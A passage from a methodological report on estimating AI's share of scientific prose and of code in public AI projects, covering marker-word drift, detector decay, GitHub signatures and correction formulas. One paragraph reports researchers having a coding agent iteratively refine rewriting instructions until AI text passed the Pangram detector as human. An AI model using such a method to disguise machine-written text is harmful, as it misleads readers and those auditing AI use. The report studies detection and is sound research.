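| Newer models use the word in 5.5% of sentences | 1.9% | 10% | Count the word in the new models' output |
| Authors delete the word from half of the AI sentences that contain it | 1.8% | 9% | Compare with less famous words |
| Human writers use it in 2% of sentences | 3.6% | 29% | Estimate α for old papers, where it should be zero |
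| Human writers and models both change | 2.7% | 19% | Run all of the checks |

In the last row the errors nearly cancel, so a steady estimate doesn't show that the reference text still works.

### Words that authors and models abandon

"Delve" is the best-known example. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked word use in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly named "delve", "intricate", "realm" and a few other words as signs of ChatGPT, and use of these words began to fall in April. "Significant", which ChatGPT also tends to use but which arouses less suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were avoiding words with a bad reputation. They point out that the fall began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which another group had given as the cause.

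Newer models have since reinforced this trend. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models from four companies rewrite 2,000 pre-ChatGPT abstracts, and found that the newer ones had dropped "delve" and "intricate". In the full text of 2.5 million papers, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Of the 14,484 words they tested, 71 rose and then fell like this, while 796 showed a lasting rise after 2022. So most marker words are still useful, except for the famous ones. The rise and fall was strongest in computer science, which makes it a particular problem for a series about AI research.

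New markers also appear. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted the phrase "rather than" in papers on language processing. Its frequency rose from 0.13 per thousand words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026, and was higher still in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts. A word list from 2023 would miss this increase. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) concludes that no stable list of marker words can capture the change in scientific prose, which also extends to word length and sentence structure.

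When a word like "delve" becomes less common in papers, the right correction depends on the cause. If newer models use it less, adding their output to the reference text corrects the estimate. But if authors delete it by hand, raw model output will still contain it and the estimate will stay too low. Authors can also tell the model to avoid certain words. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four telltale words, it used them less but didn't stop entirely, so the reference text should include some output from prompts like this.

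The safest words for estimating AI use are those that writers have no reason to delete. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that authors are keeping "underscore" because it sounds normal in a paper, but replacing "delve" and "showcase". Geng and Trotta recommend tracking very common words, including "is" and "are", which have become rarer in abstracts as AI use has grown.

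### New models and deliberate rewriting

Detectors that judge whole texts also depend on old examples. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested the Pangram detector on abstracts that GPT 5.4 had rewritten, soon after that model's release in March 2026. Pangram labeled only 34% of them AI-written or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on older models. It improved greatly after an update in May. Pangram's makers had reported 99.5% detection of GPT 5.4, and Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in text length or prompts might explain the gap.

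The effect on a series could be large. If AI wrote 20% of abstracts, half of them with the new model, a detector that caught 96% of the older half and 34% of the newer half would flag 13% of all abstracts. Anyone who still assumed 96% detection would estimate α at 13.5%. After the update the estimate would return to 20%, so the series would show a dip and a recovery even though AI's share had stayed the same.

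Deliberate evasion can reduce detection even further. Ren and colleagues had a coding agent write instructions for rewriting AI text, test the results on Pangram and revise the instructions until the text passed as human. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% to 27%. If a fifth of all AI text were rewritten this way, a true α of 20% would be estimated as 17%. This would be a smaller problem than the release of a popular new model, but it could grow if conferences began to punish AI use, because authors would have more reason to hide it.

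### Human writers change too

Measuring how human writing has changed since 2022 requires knowing which papers humans wrote. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by acting as if AI writing tools had arrived after 2010. They fitted Liang and colleagues' method to abstracts from 2010 and applied it to later human abstracts, where the true α was practically zero. The estimated α rose from 2.3% for 2010 to 15.1% for 2020.

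That is a false rise of about 1.3 points a year from ordinary changes in scientific English and in what people write about. Over a short gap, the error is small. The 2020 reference text of Liang and colleagues gave only 2.4% for November 2022. But at 1.3 points a year, using the same reference text would raise the false α for purely human writing by about 8 points by 2026. In a collection half written by AI, this would add about 4 points to the estimate, since only the human half contributes to the error.

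AI may speed up the change, because people pick up its vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for this in unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in a model's sentences. They compared each word's frequency with a series built from other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its comparison series 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. "Delve" later fell below its series, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above theirs. Among the 36 words most characteristic of GPT models, the median peak was about 50% above the comparison.

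They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%. This shows that a brief conversation can change someone's word choice, at least for a few minutes.

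If human use of the word in the example rose by 50%, from 1% to 1.5% of sentences, the estimate would rise from 20% to 24%. The doubling that raised the estimate to 29% is larger than expected for a typical marker word, based on the speech data. But researchers read a lot of AI-edited prose, and their writing may have changed more than podcasters' speech.

### Authors' first language and field

Human writing also differs between groups of authors, so one set of human frequencies doesn't suit everyone. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, divided journal papers into 234 groups by country and field. They used text from 2020 as the human reference, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase it to make the AI reference, and estimated α for papers from 2021, when the true value was close to zero.

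With one pooled reference text, the estimates averaged 4.4%, but they were about 9% for the United States and other mainly English-speaking countries and at most 1% for Russia. They were below 1% in mathematics and 17% in economics and management. Apparently, fluent English academic prose already resembled the model's style. When Wu and Yao gave each group its own reference text, the average stayed about the same, but the standard deviation across groups fell from 5.2 to 1.6 percentage points. For 2025, the pooled text overestimated AI use in English-speaking countries and in computer science, compared with the group-specific texts.

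This is the opposite of a better-known bias, in which detectors mistake the writing of English learners for AI text. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the method, so each series needs its own test, and a correction from another detector can't be reused. Liang and colleagues point out that author affiliation is only a rough guide to first language, because many researchers work abroad.

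Groups of writers also differ in how much they actually use AI, which further complicates the comparison. Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, found that non-native speakers and junior researchers were more likely to have GPT revise their abstracts. Non-native speakers may also have more reason to hide that use. Liang and colleagues cite research in which peer reviewers treated "delve" as a sign of a non-native author, and writers removed such words in anticipation.

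Changes in the mix of authors can shift the overall estimate considerably. Suppose the share of biomedical papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers grew from 50% to 70%. If the estimates for each group stayed at their 2025 levels, 72% for these countries and 37% for the rest, the overall estimate would rise from 54.5% to 61.5%. Publishing a second series with the mix of countries and fields held constant would separate this effect from changes in behaviour.

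### Editing and authorship

Even an exact α would not measure AI's contribution to the research. A researcher could do all the work and then have a model rewrite the paper, which would give an α near 100%. α would be zero if AI agents ran every experiment and a person wrote the paper. So α is neither an upper nor a lower bound on AI's share of the research.

In *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether writers more often use AI to edit whole papers or to write a few passages. They reasoned that editing should leave AI style throughout a paper, while writing a few passages should leave patches of it in human text.

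They first had GPT-3.5 rewrite sections of 2021 preprints and scored each word by how much more common it was in the rewrites than in the originals. The running total of these scores through a paper forms a line whose slope changes wherever the style does. The PELT algorithm searches for these changes, subtracting a penalty for each one it reports. The smallest penalty at which it reports none measures how patchy the paper's style is.

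To test the measure, they compared three kinds of text. Average patchiness was 0.39 for the originals, 0.34 for full rewrites and 0.45 for human text with an added AI paragraph averaging 19% of the original's length. The standard deviations were 0.13 to 0.16, so the groups overlap heavily and the measure is useful only for averages.

They then applied it to 2,408 preprints from January 2023 to May 2025. After they adjusted for length, the correlation between AI style and patchiness was indistinguishable from zero (about −0.02). The AI scores of a paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion were also correlated with each other, at 0.56 to 0.62. DeHaan and colleagues concluded that authors rarely have a model write only part of a paper, and that most AI use is editing or translation.

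The result is weaker evidence than the title suggests. In DeHaan and colleagues' own test, full rewrites were less patchy than human text, while added paragraphs made it more patchy, so a collection with both kinds of AI use could show no correlation. They acknowledge that the method also can't distinguish a paper written entirely by AI from one edited entirely by AI. They examined only abstracts, introductions and conclusions, so they couldn't have noticed if authors used AI in those sections but not in the methods section. They also used GPT-3.5 as the reference for papers up to 2025, which exposes the study to the drift described above. At most, the result suggests that patches of AI text weren't the dominant pattern in these three sections before mid-2025.

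Partly AI-written text is hard for detectors to classify too. In *PaLD*, Lei, Hsu and Chen (2025) gradually replaced the sentences of two human texts with AI ones. A standard detector classed one text as human until AI had written 75% of it, and classed the other as AI at 25%. They also built a tool that estimates the percentage of AI text within a document, which would be a better unit than a yes-or-no verdict but would still measure only the wording.

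The depth of editing can also change over time. Cong and Zhu trained models to recognise six kinds of GPT revision in arXiv abstracts. Among the abstracts they identified as GPT-revised, the share with only grammar corrections fell from 22% in the first quarter of 2023 to 9.7% in the fourth, while the share with comprehensive revisions rose from 19.5% to 27.7%. The six kinds overlap, so the exact shares are uncertain.

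Such a shift raises α without any new users, because light corrections have little effect on the mixture method's estimate. If 40% of authors use AI and a quarter of those users have it rewrite everything, α is about 10%. If half of them do, α is about 20%. AI does produce more of the text in the second case, but the increase doesn't mean that the number of users or AI's share of the research has doubled.

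Other features of papers give some support to the editing interpretation. Bekkerman and colleagues found few breaks after 2022 in trends in the structure and topics of papers, even though some words became much more common. But AI could do much of the research behind a conventionally structured paper, and the study's data end in 2025. The accurate label for the text series is "sentences that AI wrote or substantially rewrote".

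### Maintaining the series

The first check is to estimate α for papers from before 2022, where any result above zero is an error. The gap in years between the reference text and the test papers should match the gap in actual use. For example, fitting the method to papers from 2015 and testing it on papers from 2021 indicates how 2020 reference text will perform on 2026 papers. Each field and group of countries needs its own test. General benchmarks can't replace these tests. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that a seemingly strong detector labelled most human text from unfamiliar domains as AI, and that more training data from other sources did not solve the problem.

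The false α from this test, f, gives a correction:

$$\alpha = \frac{\hat\alpha - f}{1 - f}$$

In the example where human use of the word rose to 2%, purely human text would give f = 0.01/0.09, or 11.1%. Correcting the estimate of 28.9% gives 0.178/0.889, or the true 20%. Subtracting f without dividing by 1 − f would give 17.8%, which is too low because only the human part of the collection contributes the error.

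The second task is to make new AI reference text for each generation of models. It should come from several models and prompts, including light editing, full rewriting and instructions to avoid famous AI words. The old text should stay in the mixture because authors don't all switch at once. Suppose that 10% of sentences come from the old model and 10% from the new one, and take two words:

| | Human text | Old model | New model | Observed |
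|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 2.35% |
| Second word | 2% | 2% | 12% | 3.0% |

Write x for the old model's share and y for the new one's. Each word gives an equation for its excess over human text, in percentage points:

$$9x + 4.5y = 1.35, \qquad 0x + 10y = 1.0$$

The solution is x = y = 10%, so α is 20%. An estimate from the first word alone, with only the old model as reference, would be 15%.

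Geng and colleagues used a larger version of this calculation, with many words, models and prompts. For arXiv abstracts, the share resembling GPT-3.5's style rose and then fell, as expected if users moved to newer models. The estimates for individual models are less reliable than the total, because similar models tend to use similar words.

Every change to the reference text or word list creates a new vintage, a version of the series with one fixed method. The maintainer should run the old and new vintages on the same papers for at least a year. If the old vintage gives 10% and the new one 20% for the same month, the ten-point difference comes from the method. The maintainer can then recalculate earlier months with the new vintage, back to the release of the new models. The maintainer should handle every update to a commercial detector the same way, recording the detector's version and keeping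 the papers to score them again.

The last check is to hold some words out of the main estimate and calculate α from them separately. A famous word might give 10% while an inconspicuous one still gives 20%, which would suggest that authors are deleting the famous one. In tests on 2022 papers, Liang and colleagues' estimates from adjectives, adverbs and verbs were all within 3.5 percentage points of the truth, so a much larger gap between groups of words would be a warning. Some gaps only arise because the words are weak indicators. Geng and colleagues' estimates fluctuated more with 126 function words, such as "the" and "of", than with 2,741 common words. Publishing the held-out list a year late would give authors less chance to react to it while still letting others check the work.

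### What re-fitting can't repair

New AI text is easy to generate, but verified human text from after 2022 is scarce. Researchers could get some by paying people to write without AI, though Ren and colleagues caution that paid writing differs from ordinary writing. Tests on older papers measure how scientific English changed before AI writing tools, but it may have changed faster since.

Held-out words don't solve this. Suppose that human writers have moved a fraction λ of the way towards AI usage for every word, so that each human frequency p becomes p + λ(q − p). Every word then gives the same wrong estimate:

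$$\hat\alpha = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\lambda$$

If the true α is 20% and λ is one ninth, every word gives an estimate of 29%, and this agreement could be mistaken for confirmation. In principle, looking at how words cluster could help, because an AI-written sentence may contain several telltale words, while a person picks them up one at a time. But people who read a lot of AI text may pick up many of these words, and some topics make them appear together whoever is writing.

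Ren and colleagues developed an alternative that doesn't need recent human text. It trains a new detector on known AI text and an unlabelled batch of current papers, looks for papers in the batch that resemble the AI text, and treats the rest as human. In a test covering 2010 to 2020, it correctly classed about 90% of human sentences at both ends of the period, while an ordinary detector's accuracy on human sentences fell from 86% to 73%. On papers from 2023 and 2025, ordinary detectors trained on 2020 text showed an increase in AI use more than three times as large as the new method's. Some published increases may therefore be too steep. However, the new method is worse at finding AI text, so its own estimates may be too low. It also had an advantage in the test because the known AI text came from the same prompt as the AI text it had to find.

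The estimate also becomes less reliable if models come to write more like people. Geng and colleagues found that newer models' rewrites share more words with the original abstracts than older models' rewrites. As q approaches p, the denominator in the estimate shrinks and every error grows. If AI used the example word in 2% of sentences and people in 1%, the standard error for 10,000 sentences would be about 11 points instead of 1.8. An error of 0.1 points in the human frequency would move the estimate by 8 points. Basing the estimate on more words delays this problem, but if the two kinds of writing became identical, no method could estimate α from text alone.

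## Counting AI-written code in public AI projects

Code is closer to the research than the wording of a paper, and it often carries a direct record of who wrote it. Many public AI projects keep their code on GitHub, a website built around the version-control system Git. A repository contains a project's files and their history. A commit is one saved change, stored with an author, a date and a short message. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the shared code, and others can review it before someone merges it.

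Many AI tools sign the commits and pull requests they produce. Counting these signatures requires no reference text and no guesses about prompts. But tools and users can leave the signature out, so the count gives only the traceable share, the fraction of code contributions that carry a visible sign of AI involvement. This share is a lower bound on actual use, as long as few of the signs are false.

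A sign's precision is the fraction of flagged contributions that involve AI, and its recall is the fraction of all AI contributions that it flags. Researchers can check precision by inspecting a sample of flagged contributions. Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the AI contributions that carry no sign.

### Signs of AI in a repository

| Sign | Example | Main weakness |
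|---|---|---|
| Co-author line or footer | a commit message that ends by naming Claude as co-author | users can switch it off |
| Agent account | Devin's own account submits the pull request | misses agents that work under a person's name |
| Branch name | the pull request comes from a line of work whose name starts with "codex/" | people can choose such names too |
| Author-name tag | "(aider)" after the developer's name | developers can omit it |
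| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the coding agent Claude Code | shows that someone set the tool up, not how much they used it |
| Declared comment | "generated by ChatGPT" above a function | depends on the developer's habits |

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched account names, email addresses, author names and co-author lines, and found traces of 29 AI coding tools.

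Configuration files apply to a whole project, so they are better suited to measuring adoption. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) combined these files with traces in commits and estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. A project with one AI commit in a thousand counts as much as one where AI does nearly everything, so the estimate doesn't measure AI's share of the work.

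Declared comments go back further than most of the other signs, because developers were crediting ChatGPT in their code before coding agents were common. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, collected 35,361 such comments from December 2022 to March 2026. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 files per query, so it undercounts popular phrases. It also returns false matches, such as a comment crediting a person named Claude. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, filtered 44,616 files down to 19,816 in several rounds. In two samples of 100 files each that had passed the filters, 88 and 85 involved AI.

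The bigger problem is that some developers never declare AI-generated code. In *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (Kashif, Liang and Tahir, 2025), 23.4% of the 111 developers surveyed said they never declare it. Some had rewritten the code heavily, and others saw no more need to credit AI than to credit an online forum. If more developers come to think this way, declarations could fall while AI use rises.

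### A series for AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides the closest thing to a time series for AI development. It proposes audits to check whether researchers understand the AI-written code they approve. To help make the case for these audits, it measures AI use in public AI projects.

Their data cover 2,135 repositories in 224 organisations. They included every public repository from the 179 organisations that mainly develop AI, but only repositories about AI from the other 45, which are mostly larger and do other work too. They drew candidate organisations from five outside lists, such as Epoch AI's list of notable models, and added 18 by hand. Organisations from three of the lists also needed a repository with at least 1,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

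Bodkin and colleagues counted a pull request as AI-assisted if it had an AI marker in its first 12 commits, an agent account as its author, or a branch name that indicated AI use. The table gives the shares with 95% intervals.

| Measure | Q1 2024 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of repositories | 465 | 825 | 1,009 | 1,152 |
| AI share of submitted pull requests | 0.0% | 3.0% (2.3–3.7) | 10.3% (9.0–11.7) | 16.8% (14.8–18.7) |
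| AI share of merged pull requests | 0.0% | 2.2% (1.6–2.9) | 8.8% (7.5–10.4) | 16.4% (14.3–18.4) |
| AI share of submitted lines | 0.0% | 4.3% (3.4–5.4) | 13.6% (11.7–15.4) | 22.5% (19.6–25.0) |

Each share is an average across repositories with at least five pull requests in the quarter, and repositories with more core contributors have more weight. Pooling all pull requests instead gives 17.2% for the last quarter, so the weighting makes little difference.

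The figure for early 2024 is 0% because none of that quarter's 72,290 pull requests had any of the three signs. This shows that the signs rarely appear by accident. Developers may still have used AI, since they already had chatbots and tools that suggested code as they typed, which leave none of these signs.

The number of repositories more than doubled over the period, which could have changed the average by itself. Bodkin and colleagues checked this by recalculating the last figure for only the 332 repositories active in all four quarters. The share was 15.6% instead of 16.8%, so newly active repositories explain little of the rise.

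The selection of organisations is a more serious limitation. To qualify, an organisation needed traces of AI in at least five, or at least 0.1%, of its pull requests. The rule is meant to exclude organisations whose procedures erase the traces. If a third of projects erased every trace but used AI as much as the rest, including them would lower the measured average from 16.8% to 11.2%. But the rule also excludes organisations that don't use AI, which makes the average too high for AI projects as a whole.

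Bodkin and colleagues measured the precision of branch names as a sign of AI involvement, using pull requests that had no other sign. They confirmed AI involvement in 98% of pull requests with the prefix "copilot/" and 95% with "codex/", but only 49% with "cursor/" and 42% with "claude/". The remaining cases are unclear, because a person may have chosen the name or continued an agent's work. They hardly affect the series, since requiring further evidence for the weak prefixes lowers the last figure only from 16.83% to 16.72%. Bodkin and colleagues checked the lists of commit markers and agent accounts by hand, but did not sample the matches for false positives.

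The traceable share probably misses a lot of AI use. Bodkin and colleagues followed 337 regular contributors from early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. The median number of lines submitted per quarter rose 3.0-fold among the 202 with detected AI use and 2.3-fold among the 135 without. Growing projects and automatically generated files could explain part of the rise in the second group, but undetected AI use is a likely cause too. The series also excludes the leading laboratories' private code, most of which they say AI writes.

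The monthly counts of merged pull requests separate out 42 accounts that merge pull requests in bulk, which Bodkin and colleagues did not classify as AI or human. Without those accounts, the traceable share was 2.9% in October 2025, 6.3% in January 2026, 12.9% in February and 22.4% in June. The number of repositories with at least two AI-assisted merged pull requests rose from 143 in January to 306 in February. This doubling could mean that many developers adopted a new tool, or that a tool they already used began leaving a traceable mark on its work. Monthly counts for each tool would help distinguish these explanations.

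### Commits and pull requests find different agents

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched all kinds of public code for traces of AI: agent accounts, signatures in commit messages, author-name tags and configuration files. The June 2026 census used the December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 snapshots of World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories.

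In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits. Including commits with signatures in their messages raised the total to 850,157, so the account search alone found only 3.3% of the detected commits. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 matches by hand. All 92 agent-account matches from that snapshot were correct, compared with 75% of the 80 message matches, which covered several agents. Even if a quarter of the additional Claude Code commits were false matches, the account search would have found less than 5% of the real ones.

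They then compared their commit counts with AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex appears to have written most AI code when pull requests are counted, but hardly anyone appears to have used it when commits are counted. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how people use the tools. Codex often works on a remote server and submits a pull request, and merging it can erase the agent's name from the commits. Claude Code usually commits directly from the developer's computer. Over the period that AIDev covers, counting pull requests misses 79% of the repositories with detected Claude Code commits,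 and counting commits finds only 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests.

Whether a study counts pull requests or commits also affects what AI appears to be doing. New features made up 45% of Devin's classifiable pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The two samples come from different repositories, but the gap is large. Someone who saw only the commits might conclude that Devin mostly does maintenance.

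Bodkin and colleagues' method covers some of both groups, because it looks at pull requests and the commits inside them. It still misses work that developers commit to the shared code without a pull request.

Like that series, the census shows rapid growth. It found 315,426 projects with at least one AI commit between December 2025 and April 2026. Within these projects, AI's traceable share of commits, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. These figures overstate AI's share of all public code because they exclude projects without any AI commits. AI and human commits both fell by about half in April, probably because the archive had not yet collected the whole month. Such gaps distort shares less than raw counts.

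### Why traces disappear

AI-written code can lose its signature, or never have one, at several points between the model and the shared repository:

- Inline suggestions: a developer accepts code that the editor proposes, then commits it under their own name. Code copied from a chatbot leaves no sign either.
- Tools that don't sign: the command-line version of Codex adds no trackable mark by default, according to Bodkin and colleagues.
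- Squash merges: many teams combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which can delete the co-author lines.
- Settings: Robbes and colleagues point out that users can turn off Claude Code's marks in commits and change the branch prefix that Codex uses.

The first of these may matter most for older data. In December 2024, the census found configuration files for GitHub Copilot in 92,276 projects, but traces of it in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

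Configuration files can also help estimate roughly how often commit signatures miss AI use. The April 2026 snapshot has 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, and 63.6% of them also have at least one commit signed by Claude. The rest may have stopped using Claude, or may use it without signing commits. Signatures therefore detect at least 63.6% of the projects that openly set up Claude and used it. They could detect a far smaller share of individual commits, because a project counts as detected if it has just one signed commit. The estimate also probably excludes projects that hide their AI use, since they are unlikely to publish a configuration file.

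The fraction of AI-written pull requests that can't be traced depends on decisions by a few software companies. If that fraction were the same every quarter, the series would be too low but would still grow at the right rate. When the fraction changes, the growth rate is wrong too. Suppose AI writes 20% of pull requests, half with a tool that marks 90% of its work and half with one that marks nothing. The traceable share is 9% of all pull requests. If the second tool starts adding a co-author line by default and 80% of its pull requests keep it, the traceable share rises to 17%, although AI use has stayed the same. If users instead move from the first tool to the second, the traceable share falls towards zero.

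A change in the wording of a signature can have the same effect. Khosravani and Mockus searched for the phrase "Generated by Replit", a mark of the coding service Replit, one of the most active AI tools. They found 385,668 commits in the December 2024 snapshot but only four in the October 2025 snapshot. When they added a second mark that Replit's commits also carried, the search found 312,705.

To catch such changes, a series needs separate counts of each sign for each tool and a dated record of changes in the tools' defaults. If one tool's co-author lines rise abruptly just after an update and its other signs don't change, that suggests a new default. The series' maintainer can also install each new version, make a test commit and record which marks the tool leaves.

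### Estimating the hidden total from two counts

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many of the marked fish are in a second catch. This is the capture-recapture method, and it might seem a good way to estimate how much AI code carries no sign. If one sign finds n₁ contributions, another finds n₂, and m contributions carry both, the estimated total is

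$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The second sign finds a fraction m/n₁ of the contributions that the first sign found, and the method assumes that it finds the same fraction of all AI contributions. This is true only if the two signs are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the chance of the other. Let p₁ and p₂ be the recall of each sign, and p₁₂ the fraction of AI contributions that carry both. For a true total N, the estimate will be close to

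$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_{12}}$$

which equals N only if p₁₂ = p₁p₂.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI contributions, of which one sign finds 200 and another finds 300:

| How the signs are related | Carry both signs | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 | 1,000 |
| 400 contributions can't carry either sign | 100 | 600 |
| The signs mostly come from different ways of working | 20 | 3,000 |

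In the second row, only 600 contributions can show the signs, and the signs are independent among them. The method estimates their number correctly but misses the other 400.

The Claude Code figures probably have this problem. The account search found 28,154 commits, the message search found about 843,974, and 21,971 were in both. The formula gives a total of 1.08 million, which would mean the two searches had found 79% of all Claude Code commits. But both signs usually depend on Claude Code making the commit itself. If it edits the files and the developer then commits them by hand, there may be no sign. The true total could therefore be much higher than 1.08 million.

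For Codex, the error probably goes the other way, making the estimate too high. AIDev has 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests, the census has 201 with Codex commits, and 37 are in both. The formula gives 460,000 repositories, more than five times as many as the two counts found together. We'd expect a small overlap if squash merges remove the commit signature from work that arrives by pull request, so the overlap is poor evidence that hundreds of thousands of other repositories used Codex. The two counts also cover slightly different periods.

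With more signs of AI use, statisticians can model how some of the signs depend on each other. Such a model cannot show how many contributions had no chance of carrying any sign. To estimate that number, researchers need an independent record of AI use, such as tool logs that developers agree to share, to compare with the same developers' commits.

### Judging the code itself

A classifier looks for AI's style in the code itself, so it can detect inline suggestions and pasted code that carry no other sign of AI use. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained one on Python functions, the small named blocks of code that make up a program. For the human-written half of the training data, they used a total of about 4,000 functions from 2018 and solutions to published coding exercises.

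To make the AI half of the training data, the researchers had one language model describe each human-written function in English and another write a function that did the same job from the description alone. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. On functions held back from training, the classifier rated an AI-written function as more likely to be AI-written than a human one 96% of the time.

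Daniotti and colleagues then applied it to functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. They corrected the flagged share for both kinds of error, as in the earlier examples for AI text.

*Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in 2026, covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. The 2025 preprint estimated 30.1% for the United States in December 2024 and less for the other countries it covered, down to 11.7% for China. Its estimate for the United States was about 0% in 2020, as expected, and rose sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. This pattern suggests that the classifier was detecting AI and not just gradual changes in programming style.

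The *Science* paper also estimates that AI raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%, far less than its 29% share of functions might suggest.

A year after the preprint's 30% estimate, Bodkin and colleagues found AI traces in 3.0% of pull requests. The projects, developers and units counted all differ, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't show what share of AI-written code the traces reveal. Still, a tenfold gap is hard to explain unless the traces missed most AI-written code at the time.

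The classifier was trained on code from models that are now old. Like the text detectors, it may miss much of what newer models write, which would make the estimate too low. Detectors often fail on unfamiliar code. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested three dedicated detectors on human solutions to 18 programming problems and AI solutions from seven tools. Two of the detectors labelled almost everything as AI, including the human code. One of these, GPTSniffer, has a similar design to Daniotti and colleagues' classifier. If a detector flags everything, its detection and false-positive rates are both 100%, and the correction can't be calculated because it divides by the difference between them.

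The test was small and used older tools, such as StarCoder and the original ChatGPT, so it shows that detectors can fail on other models' code but not how fast they become outdated. Larger studies have found similar problems. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI code, found that current methods perform poorly outside their training conditions. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven AI-text detectors on code and found that they transferred badly.

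Djire also asked general-purpose language models to judge the same programs. GPT-5-mini did much better than the dedicated detectors, but its accuracy ranged from 76% to 96% depending on which tool wrote the code, and it got worse at recognising human code when the prompt listed features to examine first. Anyone using a language model as the judge for a series would therefore have to keep the model and prompt the same throughout, and test them on each new coding tool.

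Commits signed by AI tools could help keep a classifier up to date. They provide a steady supply of code from the newest tools, so researchers could measure the classifier's detection rate on this code every quarter and use the current figure in the correction. The rate might not apply to unsigned inline suggestions, which are shorter and more mixed with human code. Measuring the false-positive rate on recent human code would still be difficult, because the lack of an AI signature doesn't prove that a person wrote the commit.

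### Lines, commits and pull requests

Suppose a person and an AI agent each write 1,000 lines of code in a month. The person makes 10 commits and submits them in 5 pull requests. The agent makes 40 commits, one after every step, and submits them in a single pull request. AI's share is then 50% of lines, 80% of commits and 17% of pull requests. If the team starts squashing each pull request into one commit, AI's share of commits falls from 80% to 17%, even though AI still writes half the code.

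Commits are the least stable of the three units, because some tools commit automatically and others leave committing to the developer. Khosravani and Mockus sampled 41 commits by the agent OpenHands and 58 by people in the same projects. The median AI commit added 52 lines, and the median human commit added 28.

Counting lines comes closer to measuring the amount of code produced, but a few large changes can dominate the total. Liu and colleagues give the example of an Anthropic compiler repository to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. Bodkin and colleagues reduce this problem by counting at most 20,000 lines per pull request. They still count automatically generated files and copied software libraries, which nobody wrote by hand.

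In their series, AI's share in the second quarter of 2026 was 22.5% of submitted lines and 16.8% of pull requests, which implies that AI-assisted pull requests were on average about 1.4 times as long as the others. But if any part of a pull request carries an AI signature, all of its lines count towards AI's share, so AI may not have written all of the 22.5%.

Pull requests can be used to compare how much AI-assisted work is submitted with how much is accepted, because a team decides whether to merge each one. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the shares of submitted and merged pull requests imply that AI-assisted ones were about 27% less likely than others to be merged within eight weeks. By the second quarter of 2026, they were only about 3% less likely. Over this period, AI use grew about 7.5-fold when measured by merged pull requests but 5.6-fold when measured by submitted ones, because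 teams accepted a larger share of AI-assisted pull requests.

For AI projects, the share of submitted pull requests is the best main series because it doesn't depend on how often a tool commits or how many files it generates. The shares of merged pull requests and of lines should appear beside it, since the share of lines would show a shift towards larger AI contributions. Where developers mostly commit directly, there are few pull requests to count, so commits are the only practical unit.

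## Reading references, disclosures and paper counts

Besides prose and code, a research project produces a list of references and often a statement about how the authors used AI. Each paper also adds one to its field's paper count. The table ranks these signs by how much they can contribute to an estimate of AI's share.

| Sign | What it can support | What else changes it |
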